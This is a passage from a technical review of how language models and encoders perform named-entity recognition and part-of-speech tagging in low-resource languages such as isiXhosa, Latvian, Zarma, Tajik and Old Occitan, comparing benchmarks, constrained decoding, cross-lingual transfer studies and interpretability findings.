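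A clearer example is *Jānis Pērā Gintā labi spēlēja*, "Jānis acted well in *Peer Gynt*". *Jānis* has the subject ending, while *-ā* on the other two names means "in", so the three capitalised words cannot be one person's name. The models could still tag them as one. In English, the word "in" would separate *Jānis* from the title.

In isiZulu and isiXhosa, the boundary of a name can fall inside a word. The isiZulu *uShauwn Mkhize* is a person's name with the prefix *u-*, and *waseThekwini* means "from Durban". The capital letter comes after the prefix, so a model may start the name there, but the annotators labelled whole words.

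This may be why GPT-4 did so badly on some related languages in 2023. It scored 28.4% on isiXhosa, 34.9% on isiZulu and 33.4% on chiShona, but 64.6% on Setswana, another Bantu language, which writes many of its prefixes as separate words. *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (García Ferrero, 2024) reprints these scores beside those of a fine-tuned encoder, which scored 88.9% on Setswana and at least 89% on the other three.

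### AfroBench

The 2023 scores average 55.6% over 20 African languages. The 2025 revision of *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) reports results for newer models on the same languages. The models had to list the persons, places, organisations and dates in each sentence. The table shows average F1 for names beside POS tagging accuracy in the same benchmark.

| Model | Names, no examples | Names, five examples | POS, no examples |
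|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.8% | 14.5% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.8% | 37.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 45.0% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned AfroXLMR | 84.6% | – | 89.4% |

Gemma, an open model, was the best of the prompted models at finding names but the worst of these three at POS tagging. Its name-finding score fell to 14.5% with five labelled examples, probably because its answers were in the wrong form, since the examples cannot have removed its knowledge of African names. The prompts required a strict list with a special separator between names. GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-4, perhaps for a similar reason, since the two tests used different prompts. The zero-shot figures come from the best of five prompts, and Gemma's average over all five was 43.1%.

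The revision of AfroBench adds GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only on a smaller set of seven tasks that excludes name-finding, so the benchmark has no name-finding score for any model released after 2024. On those seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0% on African languages, against 66.0% for GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 66.5%, against 62.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Making the model copy the sentence

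Constrained decoding can prevent many of these errors of form. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero before the model chooses. In García Ferrero's version, the model must copy the input sentence and put a tag before and after each name. It has three legal moves:

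- copy the next word of the sentence, whole;
- open a tag, if no tag is open;
- close the open tag, if it already contains a word.

Under these rules, the answer ends when the model has copied every word and closed every tag. Without them, a model can split *uShauwn* by writing *u*, opening a person tag and then writing *Shauwn*. With them, it has to open the tag before the whole word, as the annotators did. The rules also stop the model from changing the text, as one model had done when it wrote "California" for *Kaliforni*.

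García Ferrero fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, on English text with labelled names and tested it on 19 African languages, using no training labels in any of them. Both columns of the table show the same model with the same training.

| Language | F1 without the rules | F1 with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| chiShona | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| isiXhosa | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| isiZulu | 39.2% | 66.7% |
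| Average of the other 16 | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| English | 93.2% | 93.3% |

Three languages account for more than three quarters of the total gain. Without the rules, their scores were low largely because the English-trained model split words following English word structure. Splitting off a prefix could be useful, as García Ferrero acknowledges, but the models usually split in the wrong place. In Basque, one model split *Realean*, a form of the football team's name *Reala*, into *Reale* and *an*.

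The rules cannot help a model that fails to recognise a name or gives it the wrong type. Even with them, mT0-XL was 33 points behind the encoder fine-tuned on isiXhosa labels. García Ferrero closed some of that gap by translating the English training sentences into isiXhosa, projecting the labels and training on the result, which raised F1 from 55.8% to 74.8%. Applying the rules also requires control over how the model chooses each token, which commercial services offer only in limited forms. Users of those services can at least check that the returned words match the sentence.

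### From broad types to fine ones

Both Latin models did worse with 28 types than with 11, whether or not they were given examples and under both strict and loose scoring. The table gives the counts implied by the zero-shot scores on the sample of 87 names.

| Model | Types | Names marked | Exactly right | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 102 | 73 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 113 | 70 | 70.0% |
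| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 92 | 72 | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 81 | 54 | 64.3% |

The longer list of types lowered the two models' scores in different ways. Gemini got only three fewer names right, but it marked 11 more words as names. The longer list includes adjectives made from names, such as "Iberian", which may have led it to mark more. Claude marked fewer names and got 18 fewer right, so it must have missed more names or chosen more wrong types. Chan's remark that recall was always higher than precision does not hold for Claude with 28 types, where recall was 62.1% and precision 66.7%.

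The prompt's definitions draw fine distinctions. *Romani*, "the Romans", is a group with the subtype "ethnic", and *Romanus* in "a Roman soldier" is a person with the same subtype. In *ager Romanus*, "Roman territory", the same adjective is a place with the subtype "derivative", because it describes land. A model can interpret all three phrases correctly and still choose the wrong label. The three examples in the few-shot prompts probably helped little with these distinctions, because Chan drew them from a collection labelled only with persons, places and groups.

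The drop was smaller on the official test, which is much larger. Gemini's strict F1 fell from 89.5% with broad types to 86.5% with fine ones, and Claude's from 90.8% to 85.6%. The best competing entries scored 71.4% and 38.4%.

Scores also drop in English when the entity types are finer. García Ferrero's models found persons, places and organisations in English news with an F1 of about 93%, while the encoder that Kaushik and Anand trained on 66 fine types reached only 66.0%. The texts and models differ, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but a fall of three to five points in Latin is not evidence that Latin grammar is the cause.

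Some entity types are also harder than others when there are only a few types. The next table shows F1 by type in the second Latvian study when the prompt included examples.

| Type | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 92% | 95% |
| Place | 88% | 83% |
| Organisation | 82% | 75% |
| Time | 80% | 66% |
| Product | 66% | 57% |
| Money | 56% | 47% |
| Event | 55% | 47% |

The scores for money are less reliable than the others because they are based on ten or fewer sums. In the prompt, the product type includes laws, diseases, rock bands and plays. The type of a name can also depend on context. *Dailes teātris*, a theatre in Riga, is a place in *Dailes teātrī dod garšīgu kafiju* ("they serve good coffee at the Dailes Theatre"), where the ending *-ī*, "at", is a strong hint. It is an organisation in *Dailes teātris pieņēma darbā aktieri* ("the Dailes Theatre hired an actor"). English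 requires the same judgement, but the hint is the word "at" instead of an ending.

Definitions borrowed from English data also cause confusion, as the nationality label NORP did in Bodo. For Latvian, Šostaks and colleagues told the models to follow the rules of CoNLL, a well-known dataset of English news, but listed eight types, including money and time, which CoNLL does not have. They put cities under "geopolitical entity" but gave "London city" as an example of a location. They were also inconsistent about the European Union. They told the models to label it a geopolitical entity, but their list of the original annotators' mistakes includes labelling it as a place when it should have been an organisation.

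## Grammatical distance or lack of training text: experiments that try to tell them apart

Languages whose grammar is far from English also tend to have less training text, use other scripts, and have small, recent treebanks whose labelling rules few models can have learned. When a tagger fails on Guajajara, any of these differences could be the reason. European languages mostly have the opposite advantages. Arnett and Bergen (2024) point out in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* that these languages are typically both fusional and rich in text, so comparing fusional with agglutinative languages also compares languages that have a lot of text with languages that have little.

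*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) tested word meanings rather than tags. Accuracy in a language rose with the amount of pretraining text in that language. Syntactic similarity was a weaker predictor and was highly correlated with the amount of text.

Two languages differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate the effects of grammatical distance and lack of training text. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of languages using the same experimental design, or kept the language the same and changed only the text.

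### Taggers trained only on English

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer through Unsupervised Adaptation of Invertible Projections*, trained a tagger on English and ran it unaltered on 20 other languages. It scored 94.0% on English, an average of 75.1% on ten nearby languages and 51.9% on ten distant ones. They measured distance by averaging the syntactic, genealogical and geographic distances in URIEL, a language database. On this 0-to-1 scale, German is 0.36 from English, and Chinese, Persian and Arabic are each 0.86.

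Across all 20 languages, the correlation between distance and accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.69. Within the distant group it is only −0.16, and within the nearby group it is zero. A narrow range of distances weakens any correlation, but the distance scale does little more than sort the languages into two groups. Indonesian and Japanese both have a distance of 0.71, yet Indonesian scored 72.2% and Japanese 26.4%. Without Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the distant group's average accuracy rises to 59.6%.

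All 20 languages have plenty of text, so scarcity cannot explain the gap, but grammar and the way words were represented both could. The tagger received each word as a list of numbers learned from text in that language and then aligned with English. He et al. say this alignment is often poor for distant languages, in which case the tagger lacks usable information about what the words mean.

They also built a second tagger that could adapt to unlabelled sentences in the target language. They tried both taggers with multilingual BERT (mBERT), an encoder of the same kind as XLM-R, in place of the aligned numbers.

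| Tagger | Ten distant languages | Ten nearby languages |
|---|---|---|
| First tagger, aligned words | 51.9% | 75.1% |
| Second tagger, aligned words, before adjusting | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| Second tagger, aligned words, after adjusting | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| First tagger, mBERT | 60.2% | 82.2% |
| Second tagger, mBERT, after adjusting | 66.6% | 85.5% |

Adjusting the second tagger to unlabelled text raised its scores by about 11 points on the distant languages and six on the nearby ones, closing roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. Switching the first tagger to mBERT raised its scores on both groups by seven or eight points and did not change its gap.

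Word order is the grammatical difference that researchers can measure most directly. In *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences* (2018), Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues took 52 kinds of link between words, such as an adjective and its noun, and calculated how often the dependent word comes first in each language. They measured the distance between two languages as the sum of the differences in these shares. They then trained parsers on English and tested them on 30 other languages. The further a language's word order was from English, the more the parsers' scores dropped, with a correlation of about 0.90.

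The correlation of 0.90 does not carry over to tagging, because a parser has to find which word each word depends on, and Ahmad and colleagues gave theirs the correct part-of-speech tags as input. The correlation may also reflect more than word order. When they stopped the parser from seeing whether a neighbouring word stood to the left or the right, so that it could not learn English order so closely, its average score rose only from 63.9% to 64.6%. This small gain may understate the effect of word order, since a parser that ignores English order still has not learned Japanese order. But languages with unusual word order also differ from English in many other ways, which could contribute to the correlation.

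### Sixty-five source languages and 105 targets

English is only one possible source of labels. De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned XLM-R on part-of-speech labels in 65 languages, one at a time, and tested each tagger on 105 languages. Accuracy averaged 94.1% when the source and target were the same language and 57.4% when they differed.

They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. One factor is vocabulary distance, based on how much 40 basic words differ in sound between the two languages.

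| Property of the two languages | Estimated effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target language in XLM-R's pretraining text | +19.2 points |
| Source language in the pretraining text | +5.6 |
| Both in the pretraining text (in addition) | +7.4 |
| Vocabulary distance, from smallest to largest | −12.7 |
| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Same type of writing system (such as alphabets) | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
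| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |

The regression starts from a base accuracy of 42.2%. It predicts 40.1% when XLM-R's pretraining text included the source language but not the target, and the two languages are unrelated, both use the Latin alphabet, and have different word orders and the greatest vocabulary distance. If the pretraining text had also included the target, the prediction would be 66.7%. Giving the two languages the same word order adds 1.3 points.

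This is the strongest published evidence that missing text matters more than grammar in POS tagging by transfer, but it has two weaknesses. The only grammatical feature in the regression is the order of subject, object and verb, so it says nothing about case endings, noun classes or verbs that contain a whole clause. And "in the pretraining text" is a yes-or-no property of 58 languages that are mostly large, with settled spelling and well-tested treebanks. A regression can adjust only for what someone has measured, and some of the 19.2 points may belong to these other advantages. (The table in the paper also gives same family and both-in-pretraining standard errors as large as the effects themselves, which does not fit the statement that every factor was significant. It looks like a misprint.)

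Seven of the 105 targets are Brazilian languages from Adelani and colleagues' study, including Guajajara and Tupinambá. Romanian, the best source language overall, averaged 81.5% on targets that XLM-R had seen and 49.8% on those it had not. Adelani and colleagues' 12 languages averaged only 27.1% with Portuguese as the source, which is low even for unseen languages. One reason may be that some unseen languages, such as Swiss German, have a close relative in the pretraining text, while the Brazilian languages do not.

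Text in a closely related language seems to partly substitute for text in the language itself. In the study by de Vries and colleagues, most languages that XLM-R was not trained on did badly as source languages. The three exceptions were Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian, which readers of Icelandic, Russian and Eastern Armenian, respectively, can largely understand. When the researchers counted these three as training languages, the share of the variation that their factors explained rose from 47.1% to 54.6%. This suggests that kinship between languages is partly a measure of available text.

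Training text in a language can also be of little use when the test data is in another script. XLM-R's pretraining included Sanskrit in Devanagari, but the Sanskrit treebank is mostly in Latin letters, so Sanskrit was in effect an unseen language for the model.

Adding training text in one language avoids having to compare languages, because the grammar stays the same. Dione and colleagues adapted their encoder to each African language this way, which helped Wolof far more than isiXhosa.

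### Choosing a source language

Related research compares source languages to find which works best for a given target. Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, trained POS taggers on 18 source languages and tested them on about 20 targets. They used the same 2,000 sentences for every source, so differences in treebank size could not affect the results. They then trained a second program to predict the ranking of the sources from measurements of each source-target pair, and found that it relied most on three of these measurements.

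- Word overlap is the share of word forms that occur in both treebanks. Names, numbers, punctuation and borrowed words all count, and two languages in different scripts have almost none.
- The type-token ratio is the number of different word forms divided by the number of words. "The dog chased the cat from the room" has six forms in eight words, a ratio of 0.75. The Finnish version has four in four, a ratio of 1.
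- Genealogical distance is how far apart two languages are on the family tree. Spanish and Catalan are very close, and Basque is unrelated to every other language.

The table shows how much each measurement reduced the program's errors (its "gain"). XLM-R and mBERT learned tagging only from the source language. The third tagger, an older type of neural network without pretraining, also received 500 labelled sentences in the target language.

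| Measurement | XLM-R | mBERT | Tagger without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogical distance | 273 | 283 | 101 |
| Word overlap | 103 | 131 | 264 |
| Type-token ratio of the source | 68 | 42 | 118 |
| Difference in type-token ratio | 26 | 25 | 13 |
| Best single feature of grammar or sound | 12 | under 10 | 8 |

The ranking does not show that grammar is almost irrelevant. The program had 113 separate grammatical features, each of which could contribute only a little. Related languages share most of their grammar, so genealogical distance can stand in for the whole list, as Rice and colleagues note. The type-token ratio counts as a property of the data, but it partly measures how much a language inflects, as the Finnish example shows. The best single feature for the tagger without pretraining was whether the language has at least ten vowels. That can hardly affect the tagging of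 written text, so it probably reflects some other kinship or contact between the languages.

Another part of the study tests grammar more fairly. Each program got a score that reaches 1 if it puts the five best sources in the right order. The average score was 0.55 with only coarse distances between languages, 0.70 with detailed lists of grammatical and sound features, and 0.74 with the coarse distances plus word overlap and type-token ratios. With both kinds of detail it was 0.75. Grammar and treebank statistics therefore carry much the same information about which source to use. Thirteen of the targets are Indo-European, so this may not hold for languages with no relatives among the sources.

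Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran a much larger experiment, with 70 source and 153 target languages from 28 families. Their POS taggers averaged 93.4% accuracy on the language they were trained on and 43.0% on other languages. For each target, they calculated how strongly each kind of similarity correlated with accuracy across the source languages. Syntactic similarity had the highest average correlation, 0.37, followed by word overlap at 0.33. The size of the source treebank had almost no correlation with accuracy. For parsing, the correlation with syntactic similarity was 0.57, so tagging depends less on syntactic similarity than parsing does.

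They also calculated how much these measures help someone choose a source. The table shows how many points of tagging accuracy a user loses by following one rule instead of using the best possible source.

| Rule for picking the source | Loss with one source | Loss with the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Closest on the family tree | 9 | 5 |
| Most similar syntax | 10 | 3 |
| Most similar basic vocabulary | 10 | 4 |
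| Highest word overlap | 12 | 5 |
| Largest treebank | 29 | 25 |

The first four rules are nearly interchangeable, again because the measures overlap. Genealogical closeness and similarity of vocabulary, for example, correlate at 0.87. Vandenbulcke, Vermeire and de Lhoneux (2024) give similar advice in *Recipe for Zero-shot POS Tagging*, based on three low-resource languages for which closely related sources with high-quality labels worked best.

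Blaschke and colleagues remove much of the confound by comparing different sources for the same target, with the same text, script and annotators. For the same reason, their design cannot explain why taggers do worse on one target than on another, which is the question about Karo or isiXhosa. However, when they kept only the targets that mBERT had seen in pretraining, the correlation between syntactic similarity and tagging accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Grammatical similarity seems to help more once the model knows the language, and without that knowledge even a well-chosen source may not help much.

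The best source language can also depend on the method. In *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026), which projects tags without existing translations, English was the best of four source languages, with an average of 79.8% over seven target languages. English ranked only 19th of 65 in the study by de Vries and colleagues. Basque and Turkish, which are unrelated to the sources, did worse than the other targets in the 2026 study, though all seven scored above 60%.

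Transfer scores can also be high for the wrong reason. In the sentiment classification experiments in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), models trained on Xitsonga recovered 74% of the possible gain on Amharic tweets, but they had labelled most of the tweets negative, and 67% of the tweets were negative. Similarly, a tagger that labels every word a noun will be right about every noun. The paper also concludes that transfer between African languages depends on shared script and vocabulary, not on family. Its best example, Tigrinya and Amharic, is weak support because the two languages are related and also share a script.

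### Equal amounts of text

One way to separate the two explanations is to train models on the same amount of text in every language. Arnett and Bergen used 1,989 small models, each trained on between one million and one billion tokens of one of 252 languages. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next token. With the same number of training tokens, models did worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones, even after controlling for language family.

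However, the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of content in different languages. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Bodo, a single written unit can take several three-byte codes. Longer words also take more bytes. When Arnett and Bergen scaled the training text to allow for this, the gap between the two types shrank more than under any other change they tried. They conclude that no language is harder for a model to learn because of how it builds words. Their evidence is indirect, since the gap may not have closed and predicting text is a different task from labelling it. Their conclusion does agree with the results from the African treebanks, where morphological type hardly predicted the scores.

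Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and reached much the same view, that gaps between languages mostly come from how developers encode, divide and sample text. They found mixed evidence on word order and less research on syntax than on word structure. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, are more sceptical of the whole field. They argue that earlier studies disagree about word structure because each had confounding factors in its design, including the studies that found word structure unimportant.

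### English in the middle layers

Some of the errors described earlier, such as GPT-4's treating Guajajara *oho* as an interjection, look as if the model was processing the text through English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, an open model whose training text was 89.7% English, uses English internally.

A language model passes its input through a series of layers and turns the result of the last one into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave *fleur*, "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no word stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English version of the answer was more probable than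 the Chinese one, and the Chinese version became more probable only in the last ten layers. Results were similar for German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training text. They do not conclude that the model translates into English. Most of what the middle layers hold has no direct effect on the next word, so the logit lens cannot detect it.

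This finding is background for tagging errors but does not explain them. The experiments asked for single words in languages with billions of tokens of training text. Even Chinese, at 0.13% of the total, had 2.6 billion. The English phase also appears when the model is preparing to write a word, whereas the mistake with *oho* comes from reading one. Wendler and colleagues think that the early layers assemble tokens into words, and the lens shows nothing in those layers. The finding might be more relevant to errors in output, such as the English glosses that GPT-4o gave for Uspanteko or the English words that Gemini put into Arabic sentences. Testing that would require these models' internal numbers, which OpenAI and Google do not provide.

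### Shared features for number, gender and tense

If a model represents "plural" in the same way in every language, it does not have to learn the idea again for each one. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested whether Llama 3 and Aya 23, open models with eight billion parameters each, represent grammatical concepts this way. They used 23 languages, all of which Aya had been trained on.

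For each language and grammatical category, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the category from the numbers in a middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks those numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Then they found the 32 features that most influenced each probe and compared the lists across languages. Two languages shared as much as 50% of all the distinct features on their lists, or about 21 of each language's 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

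The probes depended on features that languages share. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature shared by at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

They also changed single features while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present tense into a past or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other categories. Sometimes it failed or produced nonsense.

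These results make it less likely that grammar unlike that of English is a barrier in itself, at least for categories that English has, but they do not show that the models can tag. The probes added up the values for all the words in a sentence, so they could detect that a sentence contained a plural but not which word was plural, which a tagger has to identify. Also, some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on what the model wrote, which Brinkmann and colleagues take as a sign that a model can represent a category without being able to use it.

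Shared features could cause some tagging errors. If a model's plural feature responds to meaning rather than form, the model would favour "plural" for Arabic *ṭalaba*, "students". Gemini often chose that tag, contrary to the treebank's rule, but nobody has looked for such a feature in Gemini.

The study's autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text, so they may have missed categories that English lacks, such as the noun classes of isiXhosa. All 23 languages also have more text than Guajajara or Karo. A model might use its plural feature in those two languages as well, but it would first have to recognise which part of an unfamiliar word marks the plural, and that requires text in the language.

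## Zarma, Tajik and medieval Romance: adding rules or labelled examples

A labelled sentence contains both words and constructions of the language and one team's decisions about how to label them. The five sentences that helped so much in isiXhosa, and the random ones that helped in Arabic, seem to have taught models mainly the labelling decisions. Researchers working on Zarma, Tajik, medieval Romance languages and Irabu added much more, from hand-written rules to tens of thousands of labelled words. Accuracy usually rose, though sometimes for reasons other than the tagger learning more of the language.

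### Zarma: rules in place of labels

Zarma is a Songhay language of Niger with very little annotated text. Keita, Homan and Diarra (2025), in *R2T*, trained a Zarma tagger on 25,000 unlabelled sentences and a set of rules. A native speaker and a researcher wrote the rules in about four hours, in four tiers:

- words that always take the same tag, such as the verb *wani*, "to play";
- words with several possible tags, such as *no*, which is either an auxiliary or the verb "to give";
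- endings, such as the definite *-a* and *-o*, which suggest a noun;
- pairs of neighbouring tags, such as a pronoun followed by an auxiliary, each with a score for how acceptable it is.

The tagger is a small neural network that gives each word a probability for each of eight tags. Training normally adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the right answers. Keita and colleagues calculate the loss from the rules instead.

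| Part of the loss | Weight | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.85 | Low probability for the tags that the rules allow for a word |
| Syntactic | 0.08 | High probability for neighbouring tags that the rules disfavour |
| Uncovered words | 0.05 | A confident answer on a word that no rule covers |
| Distributional | 0.02 | Using only a few of the eight tags |

For *wani*, the lexical loss is −log p(VERB), so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. For *no*, the program first adds the probabilities of the two allowed tags, so 0.5 for auxiliary and 0.4 for verb also give a loss of 0.11. The rule excludes six tags but does not determine which of the other two is correct.

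The syntactic part can favour one of them. It multiplies the probabilities of two neighbouring tags together, then by a penalty between 0 and 1 for that pair, and averages the results over the sentence. If the rules forbid a pair completely, its penalty is 1, so tags with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 contribute 0.4 before averaging.

Many words have no rule, but the network can still tag them because its word representations come from Zarma text, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar representations. The representation of an unlisted verb should therefore resemble that of *wani*.

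The table shows results on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences. The best supervised tagger is a small network trained from scratch, and AfriBERTa is an encoder pretrained on African languages.

| Tagger | Labelled training sentences | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised network | 300 | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| R2T, small network | 0 | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| AfriBERTa, fine-tuned | 300 | 96.8% | 94.1% |
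| R2T, larger network, then fine-tuned | 50 | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| R2T, larger network | 0 | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| The rules used as a word list | 0 | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 300 | 49.1% | 41.3% |

Keita and colleagues did not test large language models, so there is no prompting score to compare with these. They treat the XLM-R result with caution. A fault in the set-up may explain much of that score, because in their example of XLM-R's errors the full stop is still attached to the last word, although they write that all the taggers received the same tokens.

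The network and the unlabelled text together added 36 points to the word list's score. R2T reached an F1 of 94% on both adjectives and determiners, where the word list had scored zero. Keita and colleagues did not remove the parts of the loss one at a time, so it is unclear which part of the method produced these gains.

### How independent the Zarma test is

R2T is not quite zero-shot tagging, because it used 100 labelled sentences to revise its rules, although it used none for training. Keita and colleagues trained a tagger, examined its errors on those sentences, changed the rules and repeated this two or three times. For example, an early version tagged *wani* as a noun, so they added it to the list of verbs.

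The agreement between the human annotators gives reason to suspect that the rules and the test labels share assumptions. Three experts labelled the Zarma data with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Given how common each tag is in Zarma, this corresponds to agreement on roughly 94% of tokens, so an average annotator could match the final labels on at most about 97%. R2T matched 98.2%, which would be unlikely if the rules had been written without any knowledge of the annotators' decisions.

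The same team also chose the eight tags, which include none for proper nouns, adverbs, adpositions or conjunctions. In one of their example sentences, the correct tag for *boro*, "person", is pronoun. Someone who knew Zarma well but not this scheme would probably tag the word incorrectly. The plain word list, by contrast, scored an F1 of 1.00 on pronouns and particles.

The test may also be easy. A small network with no pretraining reached 98.8% after training on 300 sentences, higher than the best MasakhaPOS tagger scored on any language, though that tagger had more labels to choose from.

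French is a better check because other people made the labels. With 15 rules written in under an hour and 1,000 unlabelled sentences, R2T scored 95.8% on a public Universal Dependencies test set. The method can work on someone else's labels, at least in a language whose labelling conventions are well documented.

Results for Bambara, a Mande language of West Africa, are harder to interpret. R2T scored 92.7%, against 82.5% for a released tagger trained on MasakhaPOS labels, but some of that tagger's errors may be differences in convention. Others are real, such as tagging *min*, "drink", as a pronoun in "water is being drunk". The R2T rules avoid this error by always tagging *min* as a verb, but *min* is also the Bambara relative word for "which", so that rule would lower R2T's score on a test with many relative clauses.

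Using rules saves little human effort. The rules took four hours, and labelling the 100 sentences used to revise them probably took another three or four, compared with 9 to 12 hours to label the 300 sentences. For names, rules alone gave a span F1 of only 53 to 61%. Adding 50 labelled sentences raised the larger network's score to 83%, compared with 79% for AfriBERTa with 300 labelled sentences, but the test had only 100 sentences.

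R2T received both knowledge of Zarma, in the form of word lists and endings, and the label scheme's choice of tags, so its score cannot show how much each contributed.

### Tajik: dictionary words without sentences

Tajik is closely related to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. In *Benchmarking POS Tagging for the Tajik Language*, Arabov (2026) tested taggers on about 43,000 dictionary words, each without a surrounding sentence. The models were encoders, not chat models that can follow instructions.

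Arabov uses "zero-shot" in an unusual sense. Each encoder's final layer, which chooses one of 12 labels, had random values and no training, so its outputs had no learned connection to categories such as noun. The fine-tuned versions trained on 34,529 labelled words.

| Model | Untrained accuracy | Untrained weighted F1 | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (multilingual) | 12.8% | 0.194 | 65.1% | 0.618 |
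| ruBERT (Russian) | 21.0% | 0.252 | 61.4% | 0.572 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 5.5% | 0.085 | 61.6% | 0.563 |
| ParsBERT (Persian) | 29.0% | 0.197 | 60.1% | 0.561 |
| Small network, no pretraining | – | – | 55.1% | 0.392 |

Because 55.2% of the words in this dictionary are nouns, always answering "noun" would score 55.2% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.393. The small network evidently learned to do little else. A model could therefore rise from the best untrained score, 0.252, to 0.393 without knowing any Tajik, just by learning that most of the words are nouns.

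Tajik is close to Persian, but ParsBERT's 29.0% cannot confirm this, contrary to Arabov's interpretation. The score depends on a random layer, and different random values could produce a different ranking.

The remaining gain, from 0.393 to 0.618, comes from learning to separate nouns from adjectives, which make up another 35.6% of the words. Separating them does require some knowledge of Tajik words. The best model, mBERT, still tagged 619 adjectives as nouns and 487 nouns as adjectives. Arabov writes that mBERT's pretraining did not cover Tajik, but Google lists Tajik among the model's languages, which may be why it came first.

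Every model scored zero on the other ten classes, giving a macro F1 of at most 0.111. Arabov attributes this to class imbalance and missing context. That is a fair explanation for function words that look like other words, but it is less convincing for verbs, because the training data contained about 1,100 of them and Tajik dictionaries list verbs in a form that ends in *-dan* or *-tan*. The models probably had too little training on the rare classes, perhaps because three rounds of light fine-tuning were not enough.

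### Medieval Romance: familiar grammar, unfamiliar spelling

Medieval Occitan, Catalan and French have little labelled text, but their grammar resembles that of modern languages with a great deal of text. Their spelling is less familiar. For example, the standard dictionary of medieval Occitan lists ten other spellings of *abeurador*, "watering place".

In *Modern Models, Medieval Texts* (2025), Schöffel, Wiedner and colleagues prompted seven open language models to tag two Old Occitan texts. Given no examples, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 75% on a saint's life and 84% on a surgical manual. A tagger trained on modern Occitan scored 66% and 80%.

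Phi-4 also changed about 15% of the words and left out 7 or 8%. It replaced *ancian*, "elderly", with the Catalan *ancià* and tagged it correctly, while Mistral 7B copied the word unchanged but tagged it wrongly. A longer prompt with the language's name and instructions to work strictly word by word made Phi-4 change more words and did not improve its accuracy on either text.

*From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (Schöffel and Garces Arias, 2026) extends the comparison to fine-tuning. The Occitan text is the same saint's life, the Catalan text is a chronicle and the French text is a medical treatise. The table gives accuracy for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Where a row adds a language, the model was trained on both languages.

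| Training or prompt | Occitan | Catalan | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 62.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Nine example words | 69.4% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the same language | 80.1% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Fine-tuned, Catalan added | 89.3% | – | 93.1% |
| Fine-tuned, Occitan added | – | 91.6% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned, French added | 80.3% | 91.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on all three | 89.7% | 89.2% | 88.2% |

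With no examples, the model's Occitan score is close to its 60.1% average on the nine African languages, though the prompts differed. Strange spelling and missing text can evidently lower accuracy to that level even when the grammar resembles that of French.

Nine example words raised accuracy by two to seven points. The prompt used the same nine for every text, drawn from all three languages, and they cover only four of the 17 labels. They cannot have taught the model much vocabulary. The prompt also added advice on spelling variation and sentence structure, so the examples may not even be the cause. (The text of the paper reports a gain of 10.2 points for Phi-4 on Occitan, but its table shows 2.2.)

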